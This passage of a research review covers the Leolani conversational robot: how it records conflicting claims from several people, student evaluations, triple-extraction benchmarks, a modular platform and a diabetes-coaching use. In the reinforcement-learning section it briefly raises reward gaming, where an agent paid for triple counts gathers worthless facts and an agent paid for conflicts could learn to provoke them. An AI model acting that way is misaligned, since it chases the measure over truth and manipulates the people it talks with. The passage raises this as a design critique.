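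This method would have given Leolani grounds for accepting or rejecting Bram's correction, but it would be hard to apply. Vinanzi and colleagues' robot could find out where a sticker was. Leolani cannot check a person's taste in films that way, and in the rabbit dialogue the dispute is about whether the camera's output is correct. The software would need other evidence, such as a second witness, before it could mark anyone right or wrong.

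### Telling one chair from another

Some conflicts arise only because the software treats two things as one. Face recognition can tell Tom from Bram, but object recognition returns only a type, such as "chair". If the robot has one entry for all chairs, two people in different offices who each say "this is my chair" appear to claim the same chair. Creating a new entry at every sighting would avoid that, but it would scatter what the robot learned about one chair over many entries.

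The 2019 version uses place and occasion to find a middle way. Each time somebody switches the robot on, the software creates a context, a record of the occasion's date, location, people and objects. It takes clues to the location from the internet connection and the things in view, and compares them with earlier contexts. In one example, the robot sees Tom, two chairs and two laptops, as it did on an earlier day in Armando's office. The software infers that the office, chairs and laptops are the same ones. On another day only Tom and one chair match, and there is a new potted plant, so the robot asks what place it is in.

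In a familiar place, the software matches as many objects as it can to existing entries. If a chair is missing, its entry stays in the brain. If there is an extra chair, the software adds an entry. In a new place, it treats every object as new unless somebody tells it otherwise, so two people can own chairs in different offices without conflict. If the same person claims a chair in both places, the software registers a weak conflict, and the robot may ask whether they are the same chair.

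This should remove many false conflicts between rooms, but fewer within one room. If somebody replaced a chair in Armando's office with another, the count would stay the same and the software would mistake the new chair for the old one. Vossen's team planned to distinguish objects further by using properties such as colour, or a remark that a chair belongs to the person next to it.

### Reporting a conflict and settling it

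When a real conflict remains, the 2019 robot immediately raises it with the person who has just spoken, and also confronts those who supplied the earlier information. This goes further than the film dialogue because it aims to get people to clarify. But Vossen and his colleagues say the robot still only reports conflicts. If Tom and Karla both stand by what they said about her birthplace, the brain keeps both claims and the robot has no way to choose between them.

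The paper suggests that a future version could seek confirmation from other trustworthy sources, such as DBpedia. DBpedia might confirm the capital of France, but it is unlikely to have an entry on Karla. For private facts, the robot would have to decide whom to trust more, and Karla herself would be an obvious person to start with. In the 2024 thesis proposal, Báez Santamaría still lists judging sources by their capability, expertise and trustworthiness as something agents must learn to do. The sample replies in the other 2024 paper also only report the conflict, as in "You say that Karla lives in Paris, but I have heard she does not".

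Even the reporting has had little testing in conversation. In the student conversations that Báez Santamaría and colleagues analysed in 2022, nobody gave the robot conflicting information.

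## What tests, later versions and other researchers have shown

The 2018 paper contains no test of Leolani. Vossen and colleagues conceded that the robot's scripts and knowledge were still limited, and they left measuring its performance to future work. By 2019 the brain held 296 statements from 164 conversations with 26 people, or fewer than two statements per conversation. Vossen and colleagues held these conversations to try out the system and did not assess their quality, so the count shows that the software stored statements but not whether they were the right ones.

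### Six conversations with students

In 2022, Báez Santamaría and colleagues carried out the first real evaluation, asking three groups of students to introduce themselves to Leolani, twice each. They told the students beforehand what kinds of sentences the software could turn into triples, and acknowledged that people without this help would find the conversations more cumbersome. The conversations had 45 to 83 turns each, counting both sides, and the software extracted 14 to 27 claims from each, for a total of 119. That is roughly six claims for every ten things a student said.

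The students then rated the robot's replies turn by turn, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The average overall rating was 2.73. Of the eight sub-scores, only those for being understandable (3.41) and fluent (3.19) averaged above 3, the middle of the scale, although the researchers write that most ratings fall above mid-range. The replies scored lowest for being interesting (2.28). The best conversation scored 3.41 overall and the worst 2.12, but each had only two to four raters, so it is hard to know how much of the difference came from the robot and how much from the students.

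In one published transcript, a student explains that "convos" are not people, and the robot asks, "Has convos work at institution?" The student answers, "I work at institution". When the robot asks "Has thomas experience touch?" and "Has thomas own object?", the student replies "I have experience touch" and "I own object". The student seems to be copying the robot's grammar, perhaps to give it sentences it can parse. "Institution", "experience-touch" and "object" all appear in the researchers' list of entities extracted from the conversations. Some of what the robot learned was therefore its own vocabulary repeated back to it, so the count of 119 claims probably overstates how much it found out about the students.

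The study did not test how the robot handles conflicting claims, the ability at the centre of the 2018 paper, because nobody contradicted anybody else. That is unsurprising, since the students mostly talked about themselves. Two students giving different accounts of a third would have been enough for a test.

### Judging a conversation by its graph

The 2022 study mainly tried out a new way of evaluating conversations. By then the group called the brain an episodic knowledge graph, a network of triples that grows over conversations and records when and from whom the robot learned each triple. Báez Santamaría and colleagues reasoned that a good conversation should produce a rich graph, so one could judge the conversation by measuring the graph, without asking people for ratings.

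The researchers explored 62 measures and kept 24. Some apply to any network, such as the average number of links per node (average degree) or how few of the possible links exist (sparseness). Others use the structure of GRaSP, such as the number of mentions per claim, which rises when people repeat themselves.

The correlations with the students' ratings were weak. Neither of the two measures that the researchers single out, average degree and sparseness, reached 0.2 with any of the nine ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation was 0.194, between sparseness and the overall rating, so the paper's later remark that these two "highly correlate" is too strong. The two measures did beat USR, an automatic score based on a language model, on six of the nine ratings, but USR's own correlation with the overall rating was only 0.088. Chance may also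 account for part of the result, because the researchers picked these two measures for correlating best and had only six conversations. The direction of the relation is unclear too, because the researchers write that ratings rise as the graph becomes less sparse, whereas a positive correlation would mean the opposite.

The measures work better as descriptions, which is how the researchers used them to compare the student conversations with three others:

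| Speakers | Turns | Claims | Extraction method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and Leolani (six conversations) | 398 | 119 | hand-written grammar |
| BlenderBot and Leolani | 298 | 6 | grammar plus spaCy |
| BlenderBot and Eliza | 207 | 24 | grammar plus spaCy |
| Monica and Chandler, from the series *Friends* | 243 | 109 | Stanford OpenIE |

BlenderBot is a chatbot that Facebook released in 2020. In its long conversation with Leolani, it kept repeating "I have a dog", and the number of mentions per claim rose steeply. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program Eliza, which answers by matching keywords, got four times as many claims from BlenderBot in fewer turns. The researchers think BlenderBot gave Leolani stock replies because its training suits Eliza's prompts about feelings and relationships, while Leolani's questions come from its drives and can be obscure.

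Leolani is designed to get information out of others, but it did worse here than a program not designed for that. The comparison used only one run with each program, though, and BlenderBot is a poor stand-in for a person. The *Friends* figure is harder to compare because the researchers used a different extraction method for it, which tends to produce many noisy triples.

### Turning sentences into triples

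All of these counts depend on triple extraction, the step that turns an utterance in ordinary language into a triple. If it fails, the brain stores nothing or something wrong, and the robot's thoughts and drives then work from that. Vossen, Báez Santamaría and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Triples from Dialogues for Conversational Social Agents*, measured how often it succeeds. They wrote 331 short test sentences and questions, each with the triple that a program should find, and compared six models. These are the results for the 88 plain statements:

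| Model | How it works | Complete triples correct | Single elements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written grammar | twelve rules and a word list | 51.14% | 67.05% |
| mBERT | multilingual language model, trained on annotated dialogues | 45.45% | 69.32% |
| ALBERT | smaller English model, trained the same way | 27.27% | 47.73% |
| Llama 3.2 | generative language model, given a few examples | 12.50% | 34.47% |
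| spaCy | general-purpose parser with simple patterns | 11.36% | 34.85% |
| Stanford OpenIE | extractor built for encyclopedic text | 0.00% | 27.65% |

The paper's abstract reports the best figure in each column, 51.14% and 69.32%, but these come from different models. The grammar also had an advantage because its designers had tuned it to this test set, and they call its score an upper ceiling. It did particularly well on questions, and it got all 13 statements about places right, which are sentences like "I am from Serbia".

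No model got a single complete triple right in 24 statements about activities or 34 about family and friends. This may be partly because of how the researchers wrote the correct answers. For "my best friend is he", the correct predicate is "best-friend-is", which a program has to assemble from several words, so a model could find the right words and still get no credit. But such mismatches would also cause problems in the brain, which recognises two claims as the same only if their parts match. In the student conversations, for example, the software stored "smell" and "can-smell" as unrelated predicates.

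Extraction errors especially affect the detection of conflicts. To detect that Selene denies what Lenka said, the software has to extract both sentences correctly. If it succeeds with half of all sentences, and its errors are independent, it will get both right only about a quarter of the time. It is then more likely to miss a real conflict than to find it, even when both people speak in simple sentences.

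People also spread information over several turns. In one test dialogue, a speaker asks "do you have kids?" and the other replies "no i sadly do not". The program has to take "have kids" from the question and the denial from the answer. Vossen and colleagues tested mBERT on 179 three-turn exchanges with this and similar difficulties. mBERT got 3.29% of complete triples right, and 37.36% of the elements. When it had to work out what a word such as "it" referred to, it got only 1.28% of complete triples right. Human annotators agreed fairly well on the triples in such dialogues (0.77 on a scale up to 1), so the task is clear enough for people to do fairly consistently. Lenka's "Yes, you are right" in the laughing example is a harder case of the same kind.

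The researchers expect somewhat better results with a robot, since people adapt to what it can understand, as the student who owned "object" did. But all the test data were written, and speech recognition would add errors. The low score for Llama 3.2 is weak evidence about language models in general, because the researchers did not refine its instructions, show it the earlier dialogue or test it on the longer exchanges. Much stronger models have also appeared since.

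### A modular platform

While working on extraction, the group rebuilt the software around the brain. *A Modular Architecture for Creating Multimodal Agents* (Baier, Baez Santamaria and Vossen, 2022) describes a platform in which every component reads from and writes to a shared stream of events. For example, a microphone component posts sound, another component marks which parts are speech, and a third posts the transcript. A developer can exchange one speech recogniser for another without changing the rest, or replace Leolani's way of responding with Eliza's. The platform also saves the original sound, images and text next to the triples, so researchers can check what someone said.

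This version deals with two of the awkward points in the 2018 design. The brain now stores what the camera detects as claims attributed to the sensor, which should let it keep both the camera's "cat" and Bram's "rabbit". A sensor's perspective may contain only a degree of certainty, so the software can no longer record an emotion such as sadness for a camera.

*A modular architecture for creating multimodal embodied agents* (Baier, Santamaría and Vossen, 2025) presents the platform as a way to balance fluency with control. It defines fluency as responding smoothly in any context, and control as giving transparent responses that follow explicitly defined goals. Large language models are very good at fluency. The platform adds control through "intents", which steer the sequence of events towards a goal, and through the graph, a long-term memory that people can inspect.

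### Learning which thought to voice

One new statement can trigger many thoughts, and in 2019 the software chose among them partly at random. Báez Santamaría proposed reinforcement learning instead, in which a program tries out choices and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward, here based on measures of the graph. Báez Santamaría and colleagues reported evidence that an agent can learn to pursue its knowledge goals this way without needing people to rate its replies. In preliminary results from the proposal, an agent rewarded for the total number of triples learned to focus on gaps and asked people directly for the missing values.

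Rewarding the robot for the number of triples it collects is a sensible way to gather them, but the reward is the same whether or not a triple is true or worth knowing, so "I own object" would count as a success. Students had already found the robot's replies uninteresting, and a reward for volume does not encourage better questions. Rewarding diversity or conflict might lead to different behaviour, though a program rewarded for finding conflicts could also learn to provoke them.

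Báez Santamaría completed the doctoral thesis on this work in 2025. Vossen's June 2026 talk, *Coaching Diabetes Patients by Conversational AI through Event-centric Knowledge Graphs*, summarises the thesis's method as a cycle. After each utterance, the software updates the graph and selects one of the resulting thoughts to voice, with the aim of getting an answer that adds knowledge.

### Coaching people with diabetes

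The talk itself is about a more practical use, lifestyle coaching for people with type 2 diabetes. A coach needs to know what a patient eats, how much the patient moves and when symptoms occur. A triple such as "Jan, has, thirst" is of little use here because it can't record how often Jan is thirsty or since when. The newer graph therefore treats the thirst as an event, to which the software can attach a person, a date, a frequency and an attitude such as concern. The software can then build a timeline of Jan's symptoms from many such events.

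Language models now do the extraction that was hardest for the older extractors. Stergios Ntanavaras, Maaike de Boer and Vossen used GPT-4 to generate conversations between invented patients and a coach, spread over five years. Vossen then used GPT-3.5 to extract activities and conditions from each turn, along with who or what was involved, where and when. He used GPT-4o mini to sort the participants into types such as food or body part. The system then uses rules and reasoning to identify which mentions refer to the same event and to place the events on the timeline.

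The time expressions show how difficult that last step is. The software found 2,376, but only 19 referred to a specific moment, such as "today". More than 1,000 were vague, such as "sometimes" or "ongoing", and most of the rest described ranges or habits. Vossen calls identifying separate events an unsolved problem, and also lists how much people eat and how intensely they exercise as open issues.

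The extraction can also confuse who said what. In one example, the coach asks a patient called Ali whether he has been tracking his food intake. Before Ali answers, the language model lists "tracking food intake" as something he currently does. He confirms it in the next turn, but another patient might have said no. GRaSP exists to preserve such distinctions, so the new extraction step needs to keep the difference between a question and a claim.

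Vossen lists evaluation and the use of natural conversations as future work. The diabetes coaching conversations have only two speakers, a patient and a coach. No published test from 2018 to 2026 appears to have measured how Leolani handled people contradicting each other. Diabetes coaching would be a good setting for such a test. Ali, the patient, says that his wife cooks and that he finds it hard to control his portions, and she may well remember the portions differently.

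### Citations and another robot with a graph

The 2018 paper has had a small readership. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed eight citations in May 2026. Its count is incomplete, but it includes self-citations, and the Amsterdam group has cited the paper often. CLTL's publication list for the project, *Make Robots Talk*, includes three follow-up papers from 2019 alone, and the 2022 study and the 2024 thesis proposal also cite it. Independent use is therefore probably rarer than the count of eight suggests. Outside researchers don't seem to have published any substantial criticism of Leolani, more likely because they have paid it little attention than because they agree with it.

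*Graph-to-Text Approach to Knowledge-Grounded Response Generation in Human–Robot Interaction* (Walker, Ultes and Lison, 2025) describes a similar conversation system, which also keeps a graph of what a robot hears and sees. Leolani's rules turn triples into English, whereas this system converts the graph into sentences and puts them into the prompt of a large language model, which writes the reply. In a user study, participants took a humanoid robot on a tour of an indoor environment and then asked it what it had observed. They judged its answers more factual with this method than when the language model received the same kind of information as triples.

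The study suggests that triples can be good for storing knowledge but poor for passing it to a language model. It measured how factual the answers seemed to participants, which may differ from how factual they were. It also concerned what one robot had observed, whereas Leolani specialises in what several people have claimed.

### Language models with many speakers

The closest comparison for that is with the memory systems that developers now add to language models. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on long, computer-generated workplace conversations with many participants. Each question comes from a particular person, and the right answer may depend on who is asking. For example, an engineer and a manager may use different words for the same thing. The group may also have changed an earlier decision.

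The best system, Hindsight, answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. A plain keyword search over the original messages reached 43.2% and beat four of the five dedicated memory systems. No system answered more than 27.1% of questions about changed decisions correctly. Yang and colleagues trace most errors to storage and retrieval. When a system found the relevant message, the language model usually answered correctly.

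They attribute this to the systems being designed for one user at a time. The systems use a person's identity to keep stores separate, not as part of what a statement means, and they typically resolve conflicts by overwriting the older entry. GRaSP avoids this loss in the laughing example. Eight years later, the problem Vossen's group chose still affects much more capable software.

Leolani would not necessarily do better on the benchmark. Mem0, one of the weakest systems on changed decisions, scored 4.7% because it kept new statements alongside obsolete ones without tracking who had said what. Leolani's brain would record the speakers, but it has no rule for deciding which claim is current. It also reduces each utterance to a triple, and the success of keyword search suggests that systems lose a lot when they discard the original wording. The 2022 platform does save that wording, so a later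 version could search both the wording and the triples.

The scores need careful interpretation because Yang and colleagues accepted a question only if a simpler retrieval system had failed to answer it, which made the benchmark hard. They also built the memories with GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model, and a stronger one might well preserve more information about who said what.
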